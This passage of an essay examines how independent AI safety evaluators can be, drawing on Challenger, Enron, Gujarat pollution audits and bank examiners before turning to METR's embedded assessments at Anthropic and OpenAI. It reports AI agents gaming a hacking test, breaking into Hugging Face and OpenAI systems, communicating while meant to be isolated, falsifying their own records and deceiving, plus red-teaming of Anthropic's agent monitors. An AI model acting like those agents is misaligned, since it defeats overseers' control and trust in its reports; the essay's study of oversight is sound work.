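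The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". The NASA officials who made the final decision to launch had not heard about the engineers' objections. Thiokol demoted McDonald after he told the commission what had happened. It put him in charge of redesigning the booster's joints only after members of Congress threatened the company's contracts.

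Seventeen years later, a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage, but mission managers refused, and Columbia broke up on its way home with seven people aboard. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board noticed that in both cases engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that it was safe.

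The board proposed that an independent technical authority control the shuttle's technical requirements and decide on every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost". Its staff would still be NASA employees but would not report to the managers whose launch they might delay.

NASA adopted a version of this idea. Soon afterwards, in June 2006, its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and Discovery flew and returned safely. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle.

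This launch decision was a great improvement on 1986, because the person who made it had heard the objection and a plan existed for the danger the objectors had described. Supporters of independence could still call it a failure, since the launch went ahead.

### The Qualified Person

Since 1975, European law has required every drug manufacturer to have at least one Qualified Person, a named individual who must certify each batch of medicine before the company can sell it. This is a default hold in the strict sense, because a batch stays in the warehouse unless the Qualified Person certifies it.

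The Qualified Person is usually employed by the manufacturer, which creates an obvious conflict of interest. Several legal requirements are meant to offset it. The Qualified Person must have a relevant degree and practical experience, and must record every certification in a register that government inspectors can examine. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person who fails in these duties, which would also threaten the person's career at every other drug company. If a manufacturer unexpectedly replaces its Qualified Person, it must tell the authorities immediately.

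There is little public evidence of how often managers pressure Qualified Persons, or how often Qualified Persons give in. Rejected batches rarely make the news. The system has lasted half a century and the industry has built its routines around it, which suggests that companies can operate under an employee's veto, but not that the veto is always used honestly.

The Qualified Person's job is also easier than an AI safety officer's would be. The Qualified Person checks whether a batch matches a specification that a regulator has already approved, which a laboratory can usually determine. Frontier AI has no such specification. Rejecting a model could also delay a company's main product for months, whereas a drug company that rejects a batch loses only that batch. An AI company would therefore have more reason to fight a refusal and more room to argue that the officer was wrong.

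### What made a refusal stick

Drug companies pay their Qualified Persons, just as Thiokol paid its engineers, so pay alone does not explain which of them could withstand commercial pressure. The clearest difference is what happens if nobody agrees to go ahead. A drug company cannot sell its product without a certificate, so its managers have to persuade the Qualified Person to approve it. At Thiokol, the launch was already scheduled, and the engineers had to persuade the managers that it should be delayed.

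An employee's power to stop a release also depends on whether the company can find someone else to sign. Thiokol had someone else sign in McDonald's place within hours. A drug company with several Qualified Persons could ask another one, but that person would take on the same legal duty and put their own career at risk. OpenAI's leaders don't need a replacement, because they can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Anthropic's published policy would not stop the company from appointing a more willing officer.

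The refusals that failed worst took place out of view of senior officials or regulators. NASA's top officials did not know what Thiokol's engineers had said, and the FAA did not know about Boeing's simulator test. Scolese and O'Connor also lost their argument in 2006, but Griffin had to overrule them in his own name, and reporters knew about it two weeks before the launch. Among the AI cases, the closest to a successful refusal is probably the two delays that Zico Kolter's committee requested at OpenAI, although the committee's members are directors, not employees, and the requests became public only in court.

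## Can outsiders stay independent of a company they depend on?

Outside auditors and evaluators don't rely on an AI company for a salary or promotion, but they may still need things that only the company can give. An auditor wants the company to pay for another audit next year, and an embedded evaluator needs its permission to stay in the building. Many people who do this work also have friends at the company or might like a job there one day.

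Economists know more about financial dependence than about other kinds. An auditor has an incentive to please the company that chooses and pays it. This is called the client-pays problem, and it arises almost everywhere private firms check other private firms, from company accounts to food safety.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of a remedy for this dependence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required plants that could pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Under the usual system, a plant hired and paid a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year to measure pollutants in the plant's smoke and wastewater. The firm reported to both the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

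This system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm for inaccurate reports. But Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, report that regulators, auditors and plants all thought the results were unreliable. A plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees (about $210), but a thorough audit cost 20,000 to 40,000 rupees to carry out, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Several of the most reputable auditors had cut back or closed their audit businesses because they couldn't produce accurate reports at a profit.

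The economists worked with the regulator to test a reform on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They left about half in the usual system and moved the other 233, chosen at random, into a new one. In the new system, they assigned auditors by lottery and paid them from a common pool that the plants didn't fund. The fee was 45,000 rupees, a little more than a proper audit cost. Outside experts, mostly from engineering colleges, repeated the measurements from a random 20 per cent of visits, usually within about a week. In the second year, the most accurate third of auditors earned 52,500 rupees and the least accurate third earned 35,000.

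Under the usual system, auditors kept finding pollution just below the legal limit. The figures for airborne particles show how implausible this was:

| System | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Repeat checks just under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 73% | 19% |
| Lottery, common pool and repeat checks | 39% | 14% |

("Just under" means between 75% and 100% of the limit.) The true readings were generally much higher. The reform cut the misreporting by more than half but didn't end it. In the journal version of the study, the economists also compared audit firms that worked under both systems and found that they were more honest under the new one. So the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding better auditors.

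About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system had reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The cut was modest, but the researchers hadn't changed the pollution limits or the penalties.

The same project also tested more frequent inspections. Recently retired officials roughly doubled government inspections at a random half of the plants, from two a year to four. They cited more violations, but the plants did not cut their pollution significantly. Duflo and colleagues think this was because several steps still separated an inspection from a penalty.

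The researchers changed assignment, payment and checking together, so their results can't show which change mattered most. Gujarat's auditors also had an easier job than AI evaluators. A second expert can measure the same chimney a week later and expect a similar number, whereas two competent evaluators might honestly disagree about whether a model would try to escape its developer's control. Gujarat's regulator adopted random assignment in 2015, but this requires a decent supply of auditors, which AI doesn't have. Paying auditors from a common pool would be easier to copy.

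### Arthur Andersen and Enron

The auditors in Gujarat were mostly small firms selling a cheap product. Arthur Andersen, by contrast, was one of the world's five biggest accounting firms when its client Enron, a Texas energy company that had hidden huge debts from investors, went bankrupt in December 2001. A firm that size has a reputation to protect, so it might have been expected to resist pressure from a client.

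In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for consulting and other services. Andersen had also taken over much of Enron's internal audit, so it was partly checking its own work. Its staff had permanent offices at Enron's headquarters, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, was a former Andersen employee. Andersen therefore had the close contact that supporters of embedded evaluation want, but it also had nearly all the conflicts of interest they want to avoid.

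Some people at Andersen saw the danger. In February 2001, its senior partners discussed whether to drop Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an accounting expert at Andersen, had objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron's managers complained about him, and in March Andersen took him off Enron matters.

Enron provided well under 1 per cent of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived without it. The partners in Houston who ran the account had much more to lose. A rule based only on one client's share of an auditor's total income would have missed their dependence on Enron.

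Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which created the accounting oversight board that Brundage and colleagues want to copy for AI. The act also moved the choice of auditor from a company's managers to a committee of independent directors. It banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and made the lead partner hand over the account after five years. It also barred a firm from auditing a company whose chief executive or finance chief had worked on the company's audit for that firm in the previous year.

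Under these rules, managers would find it much harder to do what Enron's did to Bass. But the company still pays its auditor, and audits are still often poor. In 2023, the oversight board's inspectors found that in 46 per cent of the audits they reviewed, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose riskier audits to review, and a weak audit doesn't mean the accounts are wrong. Still, the figure is discouraging for a profession with detailed standards, legal liability and a dedicated regulator, none of which AI evaluators have yet.

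### Who pays AI evaluators

METR tries to stay independent of the companies it evaluates by refusing payment from them. Most of its income comes from donations, which it doesn't accept from employees of frontier AI companies, and a small part comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), Apollo Research, by contrast, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price, because it wants evaluation to grow into an established industry. It won't accept payment that depends on its findings, or separate grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Employees with a financial interest in a company can't take part in evaluating it.

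Those rules would prevent the crudest kind of corruption, such as a bonus for a favourable report. But an auditor would still have a reason to write a favourable report if it made another contract more likely. One advantage of Apollo's approach is that its income can grow with the amount of work, whereas METR has to persuade donors to pay for every extra evaluator.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture illustrates the problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building evaluation capacity. According to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026), Anthropic will fund the work directly, although it thinks the money should come from pooled or government sources, which don't exist yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's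 programming tool, and in December 2025 the two companies set up a business group to help large firms adopt Claude. If Accenture's evaluators found Claude unsafe, they would be criticising a product their colleagues sell.

Under Anthropic's own test of independence, evaluators shouldn't hold shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture might pass, since even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be a tiny share of its annual revenue of about $70 billion. But Enron was a tiny share of Andersen's revenue too. Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the evaluations, could also come to depend on Anthropic far more than its parent does.

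Anthropic deserves some credit for admitting that this is the wrong way to pay evaluators, but it has less of an excuse than it suggests, because the economists in Gujarat raised their own pool of money without waiting for a new law. Anthropic and OpenAI could pay into a fund now and let someone else choose the evaluators.

### Goodfire

Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four embedded assessors, could make far more by selling itself to an AI company than by collecting fees from one. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

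Turning down that much money counts in Goodfire's favour, and Mowshowitz asks readers to consider this when judging its motives. But its staff and investors now know roughly what OpenAI might pay, and OpenAI could make another offer. That gives them a reason to avoid a harsh public report on OpenAI. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter would bar a company from owning its evaluator, but that rule would apply only after a sale had gone through.

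Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, invested in Goodfire in 2025, so it has a financial interest in a company that can examine the internals of OpenAI's models.

Goodfire's research is just as useful despite this conflict, because OpenAI's own researchers are its main audience and can test whether its methods work. The conflict matters when OpenAI presents Goodfire to the public as an independent assessor. A contract could forbid OpenAI from buying any organisation that had assessed it in, say, the previous two years. Goodfire's investors would probably hate this, since it would rule out one of the most likely buyers.

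### Examiners inside banks

A bank doesn't choose its examiners, can't dismiss them and must let them in, so they don't have the client-pays problem in its usual form. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, so the supervisors' record is relevant.

After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the largest American banks, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim interviewed about two dozen people there and delivered a confidential report in 2009, which became public two years later. He found that examiners deferred too much to the banks and that staff were afraid to speak up. "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in," one of them told him. (Capture is what happens when regulators come to serve the firms they are supposed to regulate.)

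The examiners needed information from the banks, and some thought they would get more of it by avoiding confrontation. The examiners had a legal right to almost any document, but they had to know which ones to ask for, and a helpful banker could save them weeks.

Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed in late 2011 as an examiner at Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman had no firm-wide policy on conflicts of interest that met the Fed's guidance, and says that her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The Fed dismissed her in May 2012. Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of conversations, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts. In one, the Fed's senior official at Goldman described one of the bank's deals as "legal but shady". After the Fed's team had questioned Goldman about the deal, an examiner suggested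 reassuring the bank that they were curious, not critical, so that it would keep sharing information.

The New York Fed denied that it had fired Segarra for her findings, and Goldman said it did have a policy. A judge threw out her lawsuit because the guidance she relied on was not a law or regulation, so no court decided who was right about Goldman. Segarra had a grievance, and the public heard only part of the recordings, but the recordings fit what Beim had found three years earlier at the Fed's request.

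*The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), by the Federal Reserve economists John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, provides strong evidence that examiners inside a bank are still useful. In 1983 the agency that supervised America's savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, moved one of its regional offices from Little Rock to Dallas. Most of the supervisors quit instead of moving. For about two years the office carried out far fewer examinations, although the rules for lenders stayed the same.

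The office moved for reasons unrelated to what the lenders were doing, so Kandrac and Schlusche could compare them with similar lenders in other regions. The lenders with fewer examinations grew faster and took bigger risks, and more of them failed. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of well-supervised and badly supervised banks, because regulators often send more examiners to banks that are already in trouble.

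More inspection seems to have restrained lenders in Texas but not factories in Gujarat, most likely because bank supervisors could do more about what they found, such as ordering a lender to stop a risky practice. If so, an overly friendly bank examiner with some power is still much better than no examiner. Embedded evaluators at AI companies face the same temptation to be friendly but don't have that power.

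### When the company controls the door

An examiner at Goldman worried that the bank would stop volunteering information. An evaluator working inside an AI company also has to worry about losing their place there. Gyges makes this point about METR, whose staff know that Anthropic could remove them if they "don't play nice".

OpenAI could drop Transluce or Apollo by not renewing their first agreements, which run out within a few months. An evaluator with a damaging finding might therefore be writing it up while asking OpenAI for more time and better access. The company could also punish an evaluator quietly, by answering questions slowly or reassigning a helpful engineer.

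However, contract terms can improve quickly. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers didn't change any of their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before METR got its employee-like access, and under the newer arrangement Anthropic has no veto.

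This was a real gain for METR, although the old veto may have had less effect than it seems, since blocking a review would have looked terrible if the news got out. The possibility of a veto probably does more harm than its use, because reviewers who know that a company can block their work have a reason to soften their wording, and nobody else can tell whether they did.

### Is METR too close to Anthropic?

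Gyges published the harshest case against METR on 16 September 2026, four days after Amodei named it as an example of an embedded evaluator.

Much of the argument is about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the disclosure understates the problem. An accountant who had dated or lived with someone at a company would normally have a conflict of interest in auditing it, and Gyges argues that by this standard METR would probably have to recuse itself from assessing Anthropic.

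Gyges also examines METR's finances. METR accepts free tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for the use of their models, and these could be worth millions of dollars. METR grew out of the Alignment Research Center, which had funding from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving's main funders are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme that Coefficient Giving had funded at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof.

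A different objection is that METR is too small. Gyges says it has about 35 staff, compared with thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that METR could even record what the company is doing. That would be a problem even if METR were fully independent.

Other people have raised similar concerns. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, a METR employee, is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Another METR employee had just arrived from Anthropic.

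METR told Curi that Christiano joined OpenAI's board only after the investigation had ended. That is a good answer about the investigation, but it doesn't cover METR's later work at OpenAI, where a serious complaint could go to a committee of that same board. METR could address this by keeping the investigator off that work. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where it can and disclosing the rest in its reports.

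METR's funding position is better than Gyges suggests. It lists a wide range of funders, including the UK's AI Security Institute, the Pew Charitable Trusts and the Packard Foundation, so no single donor with Anthropic shares seems able to shut it down. The free tokens are a more practical worry because METR needs them for its research, and a company that stopped providing them could make its evaluator's work much more expensive.

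METR's rule on donations covers employees of frontier companies but not investors, who can have just as much at stake. METR's supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Jaan Tallinn's money. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Readers shouldn't have to guess a donor's motives, though it would be odd if Tallinn wanted METR to go easy on Anthropic, since he has spent years warning about the dangers of AI.

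The best evidence of METR's independence is what it has published. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models automating research posed very little risk of catastrophe, and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support the claim. An organisation that was merely protecting its friends would be unlikely to publish that. The review doesn't prove that METR would be equally blunt about something that could halt a major release, but most auditors never criticise a client so openly.

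AI companies and safety officials offer a more general defence, according to Curi. They argue that the research community has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at a frontier company are well suited to evaluating its models. This is true and explains why METR has these ties, but the ties can still do harm. An evaluator at METR who hopes to move to a much better-paid job at Anthropic has a reason to want to be liked there.

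Friendship may not be the main source of bias. Some of METR's critics dislike its links to effective altruism, whose members often think that advanced AI could be catastrophic. These critics might expect METR to exaggerate the danger, while Gyges expects it to be too lenient. Because they suspect opposite biases, financial records that show no conflict of interest won't satisfy both.

Gyges is right that METR isn't comparable to a bank supervisor. This is more a criticism of Amodei's comparison than of METR, which took care to explain that its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude were not audits. METR is more financially independent of Anthropic than an ordinary auditor is of a client, but its access depends on Anthropic's consent, and its social ties would be hard to accept in an accountant. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. METR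 should do this, since it would cost little and might settle some of the argument.

### Which conflicts a contract can cure

Conflicts over money are the easiest to fix. Companies can pay into a common fund, let someone else choose the evaluator, and guarantee funding for several years so that it continues even if they fall out with the evaluator. They can also agree not to buy the evaluator or give it other work. The Gujarat case shows that changes like these can make people more honest without replacing them, even when they don't know each other's motives.

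A contract can only partly protect evaluators' access. It could run for a fixed term of a year or two, require notice before the company ends it, and let the evaluators publish their findings and the company's reason if it ends their access early. The company would still decide whether to sign the next contract. Only a law could take that decision away, and bank examiners have had legally guaranteed access for generations but have not always been willing to antagonize a bank. Neither a contract nor a law can make an engineer tell evaluators informally about a worrying log file.

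Social ties are even harder to manage. Evaluators can disclose them, and their organisation can bar anyone with a spouse or former team at the company from evaluating it. The organisation can also make staff wait before taking a job at the company, or rotate them regularly, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with its resident inspectors, who normally stay at one power station for no more than seven years. But frequent rotation wastes much of what an evaluator has learned about a company's systems, and in a field with a few hundred specialists, the replacement may have the same friends.

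A more promising approach is to accept that evaluators will have friends and have someone else check their work. Gujarat's auditors knew that another expert might measure the same chimney within days. At an AI company, a second organisation with different funders and different friends could repeat part of the first one's assessment. This would also help address the suspicion that evaluators are too alarmed, because the second team could correct errors in either direction.

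The second team would need to see the same evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants as much of it as possible to be public, so that safety standards don't rest on judgements nobody else can examine. If the evidence were published, evaluators' personal ties would matter less, because sceptical readers could check the reasoning. When a company redacts most of the important evidence, as Anthropic did in METR's November assessment, those readers have to consider the evaluators' personal ties instead.

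## What the first embedded assessments found, and what the public could read

METR led three assessments from inside AI companies between March and October 2026, before most agreements for embedded evaluators existed. The smallest took one person three weeks, and the largest took a small team eleven weeks. In all three, METR saw much more than it published.

### Three weeks at Anthropic

In March, David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor and secure its own AI agents. Anthropic gave Rein substantial access to those systems, and its staff answered questions throughout. METR (2026) reported that Rein found several previously unknown weaknesses and that Anthropic had since fixed some of them.

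Rein was also testing the claims in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which described many of the same systems. METR judged that none of the weaknesses severely undermined the report's main claims, but Anthropic's engineers still had problems to fix that a reader of the report could not have found.

At first the public learned very little. Rein's 26-page report went to Anthropic, and only some METR staff got a copy, with parts removed. METR's first public account was a few paragraphs long, and its Frontier Risk Report gave more detail in May. The delay was reasonable because the report described security flaws. But fixing "some" of them leaves others, and one person who spent three weeks on part of a company's defences can't know how many more weaknesses there are.

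### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face break-in led to METR's second assessment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the three investigators could learn from six days at OpenAI, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research on a contract.

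The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, including which models had taken part, how the agents had reasoned and whether they had tried to hide their actions. One question, included at OpenAI's request, was whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the intended way, and agents assigned those targets looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent were copies of the unreleased research model.

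The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They had already worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed that the scoring program would also check how they had got them. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check that the agents were trying to get round. This matters for prevention, because a company that thought its agents were after the answers might have secured the answers more carefully without changing much.

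Wijk and colleagues also had to check whether OpenAI had given them the right evidence. For their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI supplied a much larger one. They then picked 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the message board. If OpenAI had refused to supply more transcripts, the findings would have rested on a sample the company had chosen.

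There was a lot that they couldn't examine:

- **The main model.** They couldn't put questions to the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either.
- **OpenAI's systems.** They couldn't search the company's infrastructure themselves, so they had to know what to ask for.
- **Events before and after the attack.** OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July. That left out the agents' use of message boards during training since May, and their continuing intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
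- **The company's conduct.** They had no mandate to judge OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its plans to prevent another incident. They also couldn't look into how the behaviour had arisen in training.

The investigators examined the agents much more than they examined OpenAI. The most important failure for oversight was probably OpenAI's handling of the internal warning in late May, and the only outsiders in the building had no authority to ask about it. OpenAI published its own 37-page report on the same day as the investigators' 91-page analysis, according to Fortune (2026). The investigators hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims wasn't part of their job.

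The three investigators also had far more material than they could read. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Sol's summaries often described the agents in the transcripts too favorably, and one didn't make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The investigators never caught Sol lying to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

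The transcripts were also open to some doubt, because agents had falsified small parts of their own records in about 7 per cent of them. All the examples the investigators found were obvious tests, though better forgeries would have been harder to spot.

Wijk and colleagues openly acknowledge all this, and note that they could not have done the job in the time they had without AI. Using another developer's model would have been less awkward, but it might have exposed OpenAI's secrets to a rival.

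OpenAI could redact anything that wasn't already public. It limited the investigators to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in their private report, and removed some background on how it had trained and used the research model. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the redactions they marked in the text.

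In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this affected some of their decisions while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions, but a reader can't tell which sentences would have been harsher if the law had required OpenAI to let them in.

METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In future, it wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, run the models involved and analyse their training data. At OpenAI, investigators couldn't run the main model or examine its training.

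### How much AI speeds up research at Anthropic

METR's largest assessment began on 12 August, between the second and third visits to OpenAI. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. If each model helps people build a better one that speeds up research even more, progress could become too fast for anyone to supervise. People in the field call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement.

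METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who worked at Anthropic until 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them its forecasts of how a future model would perform.

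Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. This may be because most of the work took place before Anthropic announced employee-like access in mid-October.

Most of the METR staff involved concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applies to "well-specified tasks", where the goal is clear and someone can check the result. METR stressed that the figure was very uncertain.

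The main measurement behind it uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how quickly the scores had risen before and after October 2025. The answer depends quite a lot on how one does the sum:

| Method | Rate of progress compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though METR thought 1.3 or 3 also possible |
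| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

On the main analysis, Anthropic made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in the past year. At 1.1, hardly anything has changed.

The 1.4 figure is the hardest to reconcile with the headline. METR suggests two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case some of the acceleration probably comes from a bad baseline. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make the comparison with them misleading. The published evidence doesn't show which is right.

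Access to unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. The scores of internal models make that hard to believe. Anthropic had published an estimate of about 1.7 with an earlier model. Adding the latest internal model, which nobody outside the company could have done, raised the estimate to about 1.9.

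After seeing the internal data, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but called that figure substantially uncertain. If the pace has doubled, the simplest reading is that Anthropic would still be improving its models about 1.2 times as fast as before without the extra help from AI. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

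METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the most alarming finding it published, and it is one of the hardest to check because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

There is some reason to trust the overall finding, even for critics who suspect METR of exaggerating the dangers of AI, because its staff seem to have started out sceptical and changed their minds. According to Mowshowitz, the team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

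Public coverage left out much of this uncertainty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), an Associated Press story, was summarised for readers as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. That's a fair headline, but METR was talking about tasks with clear answers. Lorica thinks it's unclear how far the result applies to messier work, which includes a lot of what researchers do.

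### Two versions of the same risk report

On 5 November METR also published a review of one section of Anthropic's August Risk Report, on AI that automates research. Anthropic had released a redacted version of the report in August and had given METR a private version, so METR could compare the two.

Anthropic said publicly that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its main software.

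Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

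Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might well imagine 1.3 or 1.5, and wouldn't know that the company thought it might already have passed two. Anthropic did believe its estimate was probably too high, but it could have said that publicly too.

(This speed-up isn't quite the same thing as METR's headline figure. Anthropic was comparing its research with how fast it would go without AI, while METR compared recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause.)

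The more serious disagreement was over whether Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had done so, though they agreed with the company that those models posed a low risk of catastrophe. These views are compatible because a company sets an early warning threshold below the level it considers dangerous, so that it has time to prepare.

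"Plausible" is a cautious word, and METR didn't say that Anthropic was wrong. Cotra, whose colleagues did the assessment, went further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes. After reading the assessment alongside Anthropic's policy, Cotra wrote that the company appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

If the warning threshold is near a factor of two, as the wording of Anthropic's report suggests, nobody can say with much confidence which side of it the company was on in July. The estimates are uncertain by far more than the 0.03 between 1.97 and two, so the result depends on judgment, and Anthropic's policy leaves that judgment to Anthropic. An evaluator who has seen the private figures can at least tell the public that the result was close to the threshold.

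### The evidence Anthropic removed

METR could freely publish its broad conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said so at the top of the report and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some of the missing material was hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to leave out.

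Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If the evidence shows how to speed up AI research, withholding it has a safety benefit, because publishing it would help every developer do what METR was worried about. Withholding it also benefits Anthropic commercially, because the same information is worth a lot of money. METR's readers can't tell how much of the redaction was for safety and how much was for business.

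METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another expert who saw the same material might have come up with 1.5 or 2.5, so a reader has reason to want more than a trustworthy witness. Mowshowitz thinks the report suggests that METR has a stronger case than it was allowed to publish. He may well be right, but he is guessing about documents that hardly anyone outside Anthropic has seen.

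METR hadn't had to publish a warning like this before. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR said that none of the four companies had removed anything important to its conclusions, except as noted in the text. It said much the same about OpenAI in August. The most likely explanation is the difference in subject. The earlier reports were mainly about what agents do and how companies monitor them, whereas the November assessment was about how Anthropic makes its models better, which is what a competitor would most like to know. If so, the problem will come back whenever evaluators study the speed of AI research.

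Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but was willing to accept them in exchange for the assessment. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full report.

### A request from Parliament

Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK House of Commons committee that covers business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask for the full, unredacted report.

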